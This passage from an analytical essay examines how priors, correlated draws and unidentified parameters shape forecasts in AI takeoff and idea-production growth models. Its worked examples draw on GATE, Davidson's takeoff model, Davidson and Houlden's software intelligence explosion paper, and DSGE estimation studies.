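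*Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines* also suggests that researchers who know very little can always use completely uninformative priors, which it considers plausible by default. This is bad advice for a growth model. Suppose λ and β are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and research effort triples every year. If a run draws λ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, then r is 18, and on a balanced growth path software becomes 387 million times more efficient each year. That draw is unusual, but one run in ten has r above 5, which means software efficiency grows more than 243-fold a year.

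Epoch AI's *GATE* fails this kind of check even at its default settings. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The run also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. When they added frictions to the model, so that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research and investors doubted how far automation could go, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above the real figure.

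Potlogea and Ho left these frictions off by default because adding bottlenecks until the output looks right would force the model towards a chosen answer. They treat the gap in investment partly as evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. That might be true, but wrong parameter values would produce the same gap, and a failed check doesn't show which part of the model is at fault.

### Width pulls a threshold probability towards one half

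A prior can pass every check of this kind and still produce a misleading forecast. Suppose a modeller's best guess for r is 1.2, and the prior is log-uniform from 1.2/k to 1.2 × k. A larger k makes the prior wider without moving its median. For any median m, the probability that r exceeds one is

P(r > 1) = 1/2 + ln m / (2 ln k)

as long as the range includes one. The second term shrinks as k grows, so the probability approaches one half wherever the median is.

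| Factor k | Range of r with median 1.2 | P(r > 1), median 1.2 | P(r > 1), median 0.8 | P(r > 2.4), median 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 72% | 22% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.12 to 12 | 54% | 45% | 35% |

Modellers often widen a prior to be cautious. This lowers the probability of acceleration for someone whose best guess is 1.2, but raises it from 22% to 45% for a sceptic whose best guess is 0.8, even though the sceptic has learned nothing new.

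A probability near one half reasonably expresses ignorance about which side of the threshold r is on. But someone who reads only "54%" can't tell whether the modeller weighed strong evidence on both sides or had almost none.

In the last column, the probability of an r of 2.4, which would mean strong acceleration, rises from zero to 35% as the prior widens. Widening the prior can therefore make a software intelligence explosion slightly less likely while making a very fast one much more likely.

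### Averages that don't exist

Some priors give a sensible median and no finite average. If AI does all the research and r is above one, the idea-production law reduces to

dA/dt = A^(1+ε)

where ε = λ − β, A starts at 1, and the time unit is chosen so that the constant in front is one. Separating the variables and integrating gives

t = (1 − A^(−ε)) / ε

As A goes to infinity, t approaches 1/ε, so technology becomes infinite at that time.

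Suppose the blow-up time is 1/ε, with ε uniform between 0 and 1. The median of ε is 0.5, so the median blow-up time is 2. The mean is the integral of 1/ε from 0 to 1, which is infinite. Values of ε close to zero give enormous blow-up times, and the prior doesn't make them rare enough to keep the mean finite.

A simulation will print an ordinary-looking average instead of this infinity. That average keeps rising as the number of runs grows, typically to about 9 after a thousand runs and about 16 after a million. Cutting the range off at ε = 0.01 gives a finite mean of 4.7, and cutting it off at 0.0001 gives 9.2, while the median barely changes. The mean therefore depends on a lower limit that the modeller probably chose for convenience.

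The mean level of technology has the opposite problem, since the fastest draws dominate it. By time 1.5, technology has become infinite in the third of runs with ε above two thirds, so the mean is infinite, while the median is 16. A ceiling on technology makes the mean finite, but still at least a third of the ceiling. Epoch AI's rough arguments about the limits of software efficiency gave ceilings ranging from ten thousand to a trillion. The mean at time 1.5 would be over 3,300 with the lowest ceiling and over 330 billion with the highest, and the median would be 16 with either.

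In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known argument about climate policy on an infinite expected value. He considered a society that has only a limited number of observations from which to learn how variable its future consumption growth is. Even if growth follows a normal distribution, not knowing the standard deviation turns the forecast into a Student t-distribution. Its tails are fat, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only as a power of their size. Weitzman also made the standard economic assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these make the expected value of an extra dollar in the future infinite, so the society should sacrifice almost anything today to secure it. More observations make the tails thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

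William Nordhaus objected that this result holds only under special conditions, including that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck pointed out that any cap on that value makes the average finite, and that thin tails can then justify as much spending as fat ones. But the size of that finite average depends on the cap, just as the average level of technology depends on the ceiling.

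Takeoff modellers can mostly avoid the problem by reporting medians and other percentiles, which exist even when the mean doesn't. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs an average, because the decision depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. They therefore also need a defensible upper limit on how bad the outcomes can be.

### Draws that contradict the past

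Drawing each parameter separately can also produce values of λ and β that are each reasonable but together imply a past that didn't happen, as in the draw with 387-million-fold growth.

The simplest remedy is to discard such draws. In this example, λ and β are still uniform between 0 and 1, and research effort triples each year. Published estimates of growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and accepting only draws within that range limits r to between about 0.37 and 2.1. This keeps about 58% of the draws and lowers the probability that r exceeds one from 50% to 45%.

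λ and β were drawn independently, but their surviving values have a correlation of about 0.5, because a high λ could have produced the observed growth only if β was fairly high too. Discarding draws this way is a crude form of Bayesian updating in which the likelihood is one inside the range and zero outside it.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. One important parameter is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times more, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

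Some combinations of this gap with the other parameters make no sense. Suppose AI that can do all cognitive work takes 10^29 operations to train, and the gap is eight orders of magnitude. AI that can do a fifth of that work would then take only 10^21 operations. By 2023, companies had already trained models with more than a thousand times as many operations, and those models weren't close to doing a fifth of that work.

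Davidson first correlated the draws, so that higher training requirements tended to come with larger gaps, and fast growth in one kind of AI investment with fast growth in the others. He then redrew the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. He didn't redraw the training requirements, because he took their distribution from an earlier forecast and it already reflected that such AI didn't seem close. Filtering it again would have counted the same evidence twice.

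Correlations between parameters also affect the tails. The sum of two equally uncertain quantities has a standard deviation 41% larger when they are perfectly correlated than when they are independent. Davidson thought his correlations were probably too strong, making extreme outcomes too likely. On the other hand, his parameters could never fall outside the ranges he had set.

Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it 10,000 times under each of two sets of priors. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the aggressive set differed only in its distribution for the computing power needed to automate all tasks.

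| | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Median training requirement, with 2020 algorithms | about 10^36 operations | about 10^31 operations |
| Year AI can automate all cognitive tasks, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Same, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Years from 20% to 100% automation, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Same, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 | 0.5 to 6.1 |

Changing that one prior brought the median date forward by almost ten years. By October 2026, the fastest 1% of runs in both versions had turned out wrong. At the slow end, at least a tenth of the standard runs didn't reach full automation before 2100, and the figures for takeoff speed exclude those runs.

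A single run with the best guess for every parameter gave a takeoff of about five years, while the median in the simulation was about three. Davidson attributes the difference to the smaller gap after redrawing and to runs in which AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A model's median result can therefore be quite far from what it gives when every input is set to its median.

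His own final estimate had the same median of about three years but a wider range, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years. He adjusted the simulation by eye for things it left out, such as sudden jumps in AI capabilities and delays in putting AI to use. Even wide priors on the parameters don't cover the possibility that the equations are wrong. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

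### A full case: how large a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden took a much simpler approach in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, the Forethought paper that supplied the range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. Their model starts when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. Computing hardware stays constant, and the model calculates how long each doubling of software takes. The next doubling takes

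2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last one. The new parameter p measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. It takes the place of λ in the formulas above once computing power for experiments is fixed, so r = p/β. After every doubling the model subtracts a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Prior |
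|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Returns to parallel research, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |

#### Where the ranges come from

Davidson and Houlden compare several rough methods of estimating the initial speed-up. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about 10 times faster software progress when they estimated the total directly, and 28 times when they estimated each source of improvement separately. A calculation based on how much researchers thought they would slow down with less computing power gives 21, and a simple economic formula gives 15. Most of the estimates are above the chosen median of 8. Davidson and Houlden say they chose conservatively, partly because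 weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries.

The median for r comes from adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4. The estimate doubles because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, then rises to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training. It falls to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with larger hardware. Subtracting 0.5 for the software progress expected before the model starts leaves 1.2. The range extends a factor of three above and below this median.

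Most of these steps are judgements. The doubling is a compromise between machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. With the same factor of three in each direction, using 1.7 throughout the chain would give a median r of about 1.0 and a 51% probability of acceleration, while using 2.5 would give a median of about 1.5 and a probability of 68%.

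The median for p is the product of 0.6, for the diminishing returns to working in parallel, and 0.5, for the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than computing power. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution σ between thinking and computing power at one, so no run allows for a bottleneck in computing power.

The distance to the limits of software is the weakest estimate. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated researchers will learn 100 to a million times less efficiently than people. They then list seven ways AI could learn more efficiently than people, such as better data and better coordination, and guess a range for each. Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. They reduce the 14 to 10 because it seems extreme and some gains may overlap.

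That multiplication treats the seven factors as all low together or all high together. If they were independent and log-uniform, 90% of the totals would fall between roughly 6.5 and 11 orders of magnitude. The factors are probably somewhat correlated, so the right spread is wider than this but narrower than the one from multiplying the extremes.

#### What the simulation gives

In 57% of runs, the explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and in 18% it compresses at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20%, and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They define a year of AI progress as a year at the recent pace, and assume that software and computing power each contributed half of that progress. Three years of AI progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

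The prior on the initial speed-up alone can produce almost the same answers. Suppose software progress jumps by a factor f and then stays at that pace. One year then contains f/2 years of AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires f to be at least 6. The log-uniform prior from 2 to 32 gives this a probability of 60%. Fitting in ten years of progress requires f to be at least 20, which has a probability of 17%.

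The match is partly luck, since acceleration in some runs offsets slowing and physical limits in others. The two calculations don't agree over shorter periods. The constant-pace calculation gives a 21% chance of three years of progress within four months, compared with 41% in the full model. Still, the headline figures for one year depend heavily on the first prior. If its median were 15 instead of 8, with the same relative width, the constant-pace calculation would give 83% and 40%.

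The paper's two variants also suggest that the priors matter more than the model's mechanics. Adding the time needed to retrain AI systems raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 19%. In a variant where AI gradually speeds up research, the chance rose from 17% to 32%. That variant also used higher priors for r and for the distance to the limits, and Davidson and Houlden think those priors explain the increase.

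The paper concludes that without a major change in how AI works, progress won't average 30 times its past rate over a year. The priors rule out such a year before anyone runs the model. It would require 30 years of progress at the past rate, and the prior on the distance to the limits stops at 16.

#### Should the draws be independent?

Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently and discuss whether they should have drawn p and β instead, since those are more basic. They defend their choice on the grounds that the best evidence concerns r. If evidence shows that r is 2, a higher p has to come with a higher β.

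This is a good argument. Drawing p and r independently gives the logarithms of p and β a correlation of about 0.5, an effect similar to that of filtering out impossible draws of λ and β. But the argument doesn't justify drawing the initial speed-up independently, as the model also does, because in the paper's economic formula a lower p goes with a smaller speed-up. If p falls to 0.15 because thinking contributes less to research, the formula gives a speed-up of about 4, but the simulation can combine that p with a speed-up of 32.

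#### The complaint about crude inputs

Soon after publication, one critic objected that the paper was far more detailed and formal than its evidence justified. The paper puts the possible gain from better data at 3 to 300 times, and the critic saw no reason why it couldn't be three thousand or three million. Many of the other inputs came from asking a handful of people to guess. The critic worried that most readers would see a simulation with probability distributions and assume the forecast rested on much more evidence than it did.

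Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length came from trying to estimate the inputs carefully. He said that since he had to give ranges anyway, a simulation just showed what they implied and let other people substitute their own. The paper already warned about "garbage in, garbage out". But he agreed that the limits of software were especially uncertain and that a much wider range would be fair. He also added warnings about guesswork and removed "exactly" from a statement that the paper forecast exactly how big the explosion would be.

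Davidson is right that leaving out the simulation wouldn't have improved the guesses, but the critic is also right that a reader could mistake the output for evidence about the inputs. This problem affects the two headline figures differently. When Davidson reran the model with the upper limit on software raised by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The ten-year figure therefore depends on a limit that nobody knows how to estimate. The three-year figure depends less on that limit, but it also depends on an initial speed-up estimated largely from small surveys of researchers.

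## What a short historical record can and cannot identify

Most of the spread in these forecasts comes from priors that the data have hardly changed. A longer record could narrow some of them, but only where different values of the parameter would have produced different records, a property statisticians call identification. Porthiyas and colleagues give a simple example of a model without this property. If tumour cells divide at rate a and die at rate b, the tumour grows at rate a − b, so measurements of its size, even in more mice, can't distinguish fast division with many deaths from slow division with few. The idea-production law has the same problem whenever research and technology both grow steadily.

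### One ratio from two exponents

Under the law, technology grows at a rate of g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Balanced growth keeps g_A from changing, which makes the left-hand side zero and leaves λ/β = g_A/g_R. The record contains two growth rates, and their ratio is r.

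Suppose research effort grew by 5% a year and technology by 1.25%, so that r = 0.25. A modeller can pick any positive λ and set β = 4λ. If A and R both equal 1 in the first year, δ is the growth rate in that year, 1.25%. After t years, R^λ has grown by a factor of e^(0.05λt) and A^(−4λ) has shrunk by the same factor, so the predicted growth rate is still 1.25%, whether λ is 0.1 or 2.

Every pair of exponents on the line β = 4λ therefore has the same likelihood, so the posterior along that line has the same shape as the prior. A thousand more years of steady growth would let us estimate r very precisely but would add no information about where on the line the exponents lie.

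For fields with little data, Erdil and colleagues recommend "fairly uninformative" priors such as the half-Cauchy, a distribution over positive numbers with a very fat upper tail. If both exponents have half-Cauchy priors with a scale of one, and we then learn that r is exactly 0.25, λ has a median of 0.5 and a 5–95% range of 0.10 to 2.5. A tenfold increase in research effort raises the growth rate by 26% at the bottom of that range and multiplies it by more than 300 at the top. The data supplied only the value of r, so the median and range of λ still depend heavily on the prior, even though it was chosen to carry little information.

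### What the prior keeps to itself

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, shows that a Bayesian can always analyse a model with unidentified parameters if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one. But for some quantities, the posterior is identical to the prior whatever the data are.

λ itself need not be one of those quantities. If λ and β are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data show that r is 0.5, then λ can't be above 0.5, because β can't be above 1. The mean of λ falls from 0.5 to 0.33. This looks like learning, but it happened only because the modeller had capped β at 1. The quantity that stays put in this example is the larger of the two exponents. Its mean is two thirds before the data arrive and two thirds afterwards, for any value of r.

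Improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, are riskier. Poirier warns that they can give improper posteriors, as the uniform prior on climate sensitivity did. A flat prior over all positive λ has the same problem here, and the answer again depends on where the modeller cuts off the range. If the prior on λ is flat and independent of r, the posterior mean of λ is 0.5 if the range ends at 1, but 5 if it ends at 10.

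### A tenfold jump in research

Extrapolating steady growth requires only r, not separate values of λ and β. But a takeoff model usually begins with a sudden jump in research effort as AI systems take over research from people. A tenfold jump initially multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ, which is 2.0 if λ = 0.3 and 7.9 if λ = 0.9.

The boost then fades, because technology that has advanced further is harder to improve. If research effort jumps by a factor J and then goes on growing at its old rate, solving the law gives technology's lead over the path it would otherwise have followed:

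lead after t years = [J^λ − (J^λ − 1) e^(−λ g_R t)]^(1/β)

The table uses J = 10, r = 1 and research effort that triples each year apart from the jump.

| Time since the jump | Lead if λ = 0.3 | Lead if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 times | 6.5 times |
| 3 years | 5.0 times | 9.5 times |
| Long run | 10 times | 10 times |

The two columns have the same history before the jump and the same long-run lead, J^r. They differ in the first few years after the jump, which are the years a takeoff forecast is about.

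### Departures from steady growth

Only a record in which research effort speeds up or slows down can separate the exponents. Erdil and colleagues show this by taking logarithms of the growth rate:

ln g_A = ln δ − β ln A + λ ln R

This is a linear regression on ln A and ln R. If both rise along straight lines, they are perfectly correlated and the regression can't separate their effects. But if research effort suddenly doubles while A has barely changed, the growth rate immediately rises by 23% when λ = 0.3 and by 87% when λ = 0.9.

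Real departures from trend tend to be much smaller. Suppose research effort in the United States rises 10% above its trend for a year. Productivity growth, which averaged 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, would rise to about 1.45% with λ = 0.3 and to 1.54% with λ = 0.9. Productivity was lower in 1983 than in 1976, so ordinary fluctuations easily hide this difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

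Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if ln A and ln R have a correlation of ρ, n observations separate the exponents only about as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the two were uncorrelated. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues assembled, the correlation is 0.974, so the 67 annual observations are equivalent to about three.

When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to that record anyway, they got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Within one standard error of that estimate, a tenfold increase in research could multiply the growth rate by anything from about 3 to about 140. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the record, λ was negative in six, which would mean that research slows progress. They also couldn't reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13), so the US record offers only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity. Erdil and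 colleagues conclude that the usual estimate of r, 0.32, is reliable for someone who already believes that λ is well above zero, and that others have little reason to trust it.

The estimates also depend on how the modeller models luck in research. One version of the model gives each unit of research its own luck, so good and bad luck partly cancel out in a large effort, while another gives all research done at the same moment the same luck. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. Economic theory gives little guidance on which version is right, and a short record may not be enough to tell.

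Even r can be estimated reliably only from a record close enough to balanced growth. Linearising the first equation of this section around the balanced path shows that a small gap between actual and balanced growth closes at a rate of λ g_R. With research effort growing by 5.15% a year, as it did in the United States, half of the gap closes in about 15 years if λ = 0.9 and in about 45 years if λ = 0.3. If λ = 0.3, 66 years is hardly long enough for growth to reach the balanced path, so dividing one average growth rate by the other could give a misleading r. Erdil and colleagues also note that this shortcut works well for large λ and can fail for small λ.

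Cunningham and colleagues also use this shortcut to estimate returns to research of about one, and they justify it by the steady pace of past algorithmic progress. That steadiness is a good reason to trust the ratio, but it also makes λ and β hard to separate.

### Measuring how much the data remove

Shrinkage puts a number on how much a record teaches about one parameter. It is the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove:

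shrinkage = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

If the prior is normal with standard deviation τ, and the data give an estimate with standard error s, this becomes τ²/(τ² + s²). A uniform prior between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. With that τ, a standard error of 1.0 gives 0.084/1.084, or about 8%, and a standard error of 0.1 gives 0.084/0.094, or about 89%. (The formula flatters the data a little if the prior really is uniform. With a standard error of 1.0 and an estimate in the middle of the range, the correct figure is 3%.)

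Applying the formula to Erdil and colleagues' fit shows how unevenly one record can inform different parameters.

| Parameter, US productivity | Standard error | Shrinkage of a prior with standard deviation 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 2.51 | 1% |
| λ | 0.82 | 11% |
| r, assuming λ is positive | 0.056 | 96% |

Interpreting shrinkage requires knowing the width of the prior. If the prior standard deviation were 3 instead of 0.29, an estimate with a standard error of 1.0 would give a shrinkage of 90%, even though the data would be as vague as before and the posterior standard deviation would be 0.95. A modeller who starts with a very wide prior can therefore report that the data removed most of the uncertainty while still knowing little about the parameter.

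High shrinkage can also come from the prior on another parameter. In the example with two uniform priors, learning that r is 0.5 removed 83% of the variance of λ, although the likelihood was flat along the line of possible values. The modeller can detect this by widening the prior on β and checking whether the posterior for λ changes. In the example, raising β's upper limit from 1 to 2 lets λ again take any value up to 1.

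### How many observations a long-run record contains

Even when the two series aren't correlated, a long table of numbers may contain little information. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, who study slow movements in economic data (low-frequency econometrics), point out that a quarterly series over 66 years has 264 entries but can't contain many separate episodes of slow or fast long-run growth.

One method summarises a series by a few weighted averages, with weights that follow slow waves across the record. A record of T years gives roughly 2T/P of these averages for studying cycles longer than P years. Sixty-six years of data therefore give about 12 observations of cycles longer than 11 years and about 4 of cycles longer than 33 years, even if the data are collected monthly.

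The modeller also has to estimate the variability of these few observations from the observations themselves, which widens the intervals further. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate when data are plentiful, 2.2 with 12 degrees of freedom, and 2.8 with 4. AI records are much shorter. Twelve years of data on software efficiency contain about four observations of movements that take longer than six years, no matter how many models researchers tested in that time.

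### Ceilings that leave no trace

Some parameters have effects that simply haven't appeared yet. The limit on a technology is the clearest example. In the standard logistic curve, technology slows in proportion to how much of its limit K it has used up:

g_A = g (1 − A/K)

When technology is at 1% of its limit, it grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no limit, and its level is about 1% below the unlimited path. A record that stops there would be nearly the same whether the limit is a hundred times today's level or a million times. Distinguishing the two would require measuring technology to within a fraction of a percent, and published estimates of AI's algorithmic progress differ by far more than that.

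Efficiency can then approach its limit quickly. If it would triple every year without a limit, it goes from 1% of the limit to 10% in about 2.2 years and to 50% in about 4.2 years, when its growth rate has halved. Raising the limit tenfold delays each of these points by only 2.1 years. A prior on the limit that spans many orders of magnitude therefore has a huge effect on how far technology eventually gets and a moderate effect on when it slows down.

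Porthiyas and colleagues examined which of their tumour measurements informed each parameter. The earliest measurements mostly informed the starting size, and the middle ones the growth rate. The estimate of the carrying capacity depended most on the latest measurements, which were also the scarcest.

The estimated limit also depended on the assumed shape of the slowdown. Porthiyas and colleagues fitted a family of curves that ranged from gradual slowing throughout (the Gompertz curve) to exponential growth that stops abruptly at the limit. From the first extreme to the second, the best-fitting limit fell from around 10,000 cubic millimetres to around 1,000, but the quality of the fit barely changed.

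In Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If that were the true shape, the slowdown would have been under way from the start, and a good enough record of r could locate the limit. But doing so would mean extending a straight line over many doublings that nobody has seen. If the shape were logistic instead, the same early record would contain almost no information about the limit.

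A component that AI can't improve has the same effect as a physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If AI improves only the second process, the growth rate of A is the growth rate of A₂ multiplied by (1 − A/A₁). This is the logistic formula again, with A₁ as the limit. While A₂ is far below A₁, overall efficiency grows almost as fast as A₂, and the bottleneck isn't visible in the record. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

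Engineers can find some limits on software progress before growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the hardware can do, its efficiency can at most double. Knowing a limit like this is far more useful than having another year of growth data, though it covers only one part of software progress.

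### Fitting a model to its own output

Balanced growth is a special case in which we can use algebra to work out exactly what the data can't identify. For a large model the algebra is often impractical, and even parameters that are identifiable in principle may take an impossibly long record to estimate. A modeller can instead choose values for the parameters, generate artificial data from the model, and check whether fitting the model to those data recovers the chosen values.

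McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, studied a widely used baseline macroeconomic model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007. It is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which households and firms plan ahead optimally while random shocks hit the economy. McDonald and Shalizi estimated 36 of its parameters from US data on seven quarterly series, including inflation, wages and investment, and then treated their estimates as the true values.

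They simulated a long history from the model and fitted the model to its first 25 years. They then extended the record five years at a time until it reached 275 years, each time refitting the model and using it to predict the next 1,000 quarters. They repeated the whole exercise 100 times. The conditions were extremely favorable, because the equations were correct, the parameters never changed, and the search for the best fit started at the true values.

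Prediction errors fell until the simulated record was about 100 years long, then stopped improving at slightly above the error that the true parameters would have produced. Parameter errors levelled off too. Many parameters became more accurate with more data, but others converged to wrong values or never converged. The data contained essentially no information about how strongly wages follow past inflation. The estimated elasticity of labour supply was about 93% too low on average. Its true value was 2.01 and the prior's mean was 2.00, so a pull towards the prior can't explain that error.

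McDonald and Shalizi also took parameters estimated from 250 years of data and scored them on much longer simulated histories. Until the simulations reached about 12,000 years, the estimates appeared to fit better than the true parameters do in the long run. A good fit over a few decades is therefore weak evidence that a model of this size has the right parameter values.

In a second test, they fed the model real data with the labels swapped, for example giving it wages as output and output as inflation. Of the 5,039 wrong ways to arrange the seven series, about 38% predicted the last 51 quarters better than the correct arrangement did, on a measure that averages the percentage change in error across the series. In the model's favor, the correct arrangement fitted the 200 quarters used for estimation better than every wrong one, once the fit included the prior. But several parameters that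 supposedly describe people's tastes or the available technology barely changed when the labels did, which suggests that the data did little to determine their values.

McDonald and Shalizi don't claim that every DSGE model has these faults, though they report very similar results for an older and simpler one. Growth models differ from both of these models in many ways. The idea-production law has only three parameters, but *GATE* has more than thirty, so its parameter count alone gives it no advantage over Smets and Wouters's model.

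### What defenders of these models answer

Many economists accept that DSGE models forecast badly, but say the models are meant to describe the structure of the economy rather than to forecast it. The aim is to let a central bank ask what would happen under a policy it hasn't tried. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak also suggest that the forecasts are poor because central banks control the economy closely. If policymakers offset every disturbance they can foresee, the movements that remain will be hard for anyone to predict.

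McDonald and Shalizi reply that a model with the right causal structure should also predict well, even though a model that predicts well may have the wrong structure. Their reply seems right for a model meant to describe the whole economy, but less so for one meant to capture only a few mechanisms.

That more modest claim has a formal version. Kano (2026), in *Distribution-Matching Posterior Inference for Incomplete Structural Models*, argues that a structural model is an abstraction designed to explain a limited set of features, such as how strongly inflation varies or how it moves with output. Judging the model by the probability it assigns to all the data penalises it for features it was not designed to explain. Kano builds on John Geweke's "minimal econometric interpretation", which compares selected features implied by the model and its priors with the same features estimated from data.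 Kano's extension updates the priors on the parameters, which Geweke's version leaves unchanged, and lets the researcher set how strongly the prior constrains the result.

This is a reasonable defence against the label-swapping test, which uses real data that may contain much the model was never meant to cover. It doesn't answer the simulation test, where the data came from the model itself. Nothing lay outside the model's scope, yet some parameters still couldn't be recovered. Matching fewer features also leaves less information to distinguish one parameter value from another. A modeller who follows Kano's approach may test the model more fairly, but will depend on the prior at least as much.

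Growth modellers can run the simulation test with little effort, and a formula gives a first approximation for the idea-production law. If each year's growth rate has a proportional error of e, and d is the typical size of the movements in ln R that ln A doesn't share, then the standard error of λ from n years of data is about e/(d√n). With 15 years of data, growth rates measured to within 30%, and research effort that strays 10% from the shared trend, the standard error is 0.77, and the shrinkage of a prior with a standard deviation of 0.29 is 12%. To raise the shrinkage to 89% with the same 15 years, research effort would have to stray from the trend by a factor of more than two in a typical year.

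### When the parameters themselves may change

The discussion so far has assumed that λ, β and the other parameters stay constant. A takeoff forecast applies them to a period in which AI systems do research that people used to do, and their values may change when that happens.

Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy can break down when the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. DSGE models were supposed to solve this by using only "deep" parameters, such as tastes and technology, that don't change with policy. In McDonald and Shalizi's simulations, the estimates of several deep parameters had correlations above 0.3 with estimates of the parameters in the central bank's interest-rate rule, the largest being 0.43. These correlations show that an error in estimating the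 policy rule can spread into the estimates of supposedly deep parameters, not that tastes themselves change with policy.

Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that people, AI researchers and experimental computing power affect algorithmic progress only through total research effort, so an extra unit of effort has the same effect whether people or machines supply it. This assumption lets them calibrate AI research with records of human research, but those records can't be used to test it.

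A March 2026 essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives reasons to doubt that the exponents will stay constant. AI could make it easier to find and recombine earlier work, which would lower β. It could also direct research effort better and explore possibilities more efficiently, which would raise λ. Both changes would raise r, and fairly small ones could bring it to the threshold of one. If r starts at 0.8, an 11% increase in λ and an 11% decrease in β are enough. The essay describes the evidence so far as anecdotal.

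The parameters could also move the other way. Thousands of copies of one AI model may have similar ideas and duplicate each other's work more than a varied group of people would, which would lower λ. Cunningham and colleagues cite the widespread informal observation that AI systems left to optimise an algorithm soon reach diminishing returns. If these systems make the easy improvements and leave the hard ones, β could rise.

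To allow for change in r, a forecaster can write the future value of r as its past value plus a shift, with a prior on each. Past data can reduce only the uncertainty about the past value. If the past value has a prior standard deviation of 0.29, and the shift is independent with a standard deviation of 0.30, even a perfect historical record would remove only 48% of the variance in future r.

Forecasters can easily leave out the uncertainty that an adjustment adds. When Eth and Davidson adjusted r for a world with constant computing hardware, they moved their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Both ranges span a factor of four, so the adjustment halved r without adding any uncertainty. If the halving could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that error is independent of the error in the original estimate, the adjusted range would be about 0.4 to 2.7.

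Data from the new period would help, and Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the returns to research away from balanced growth as future work. A surge of AI-driven research would depart from steady growth, which could let researchers estimate λ separately from β, but the parameters may change at the same time. Suppose research effort rises tenfold and progress becomes four times faster. A λ of 0.6 would explain this, and so would a λ of 0.3 combined with better research methods that doubled δ. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a second jump in effort after the methods had stopped changing.

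## What fits to AI research records have found

Several studies have fitted the idea-production law to records of software progress, and one has estimated σ from the choices of AI companies. Most of the resulting intervals for r include 1. The estimates of σ are mostly either well above 1 or close to 0, depending on the equation used.

### Returns to research in chess and other software

Stockfish, the chess engine from which *GATE* takes its λ, has the best record. Its developers measure how many rating points each new version gains, and a published rule converts those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. This gave Erdil and colleagues 255 readings of software efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the platform that checks proposed changes to the engine.

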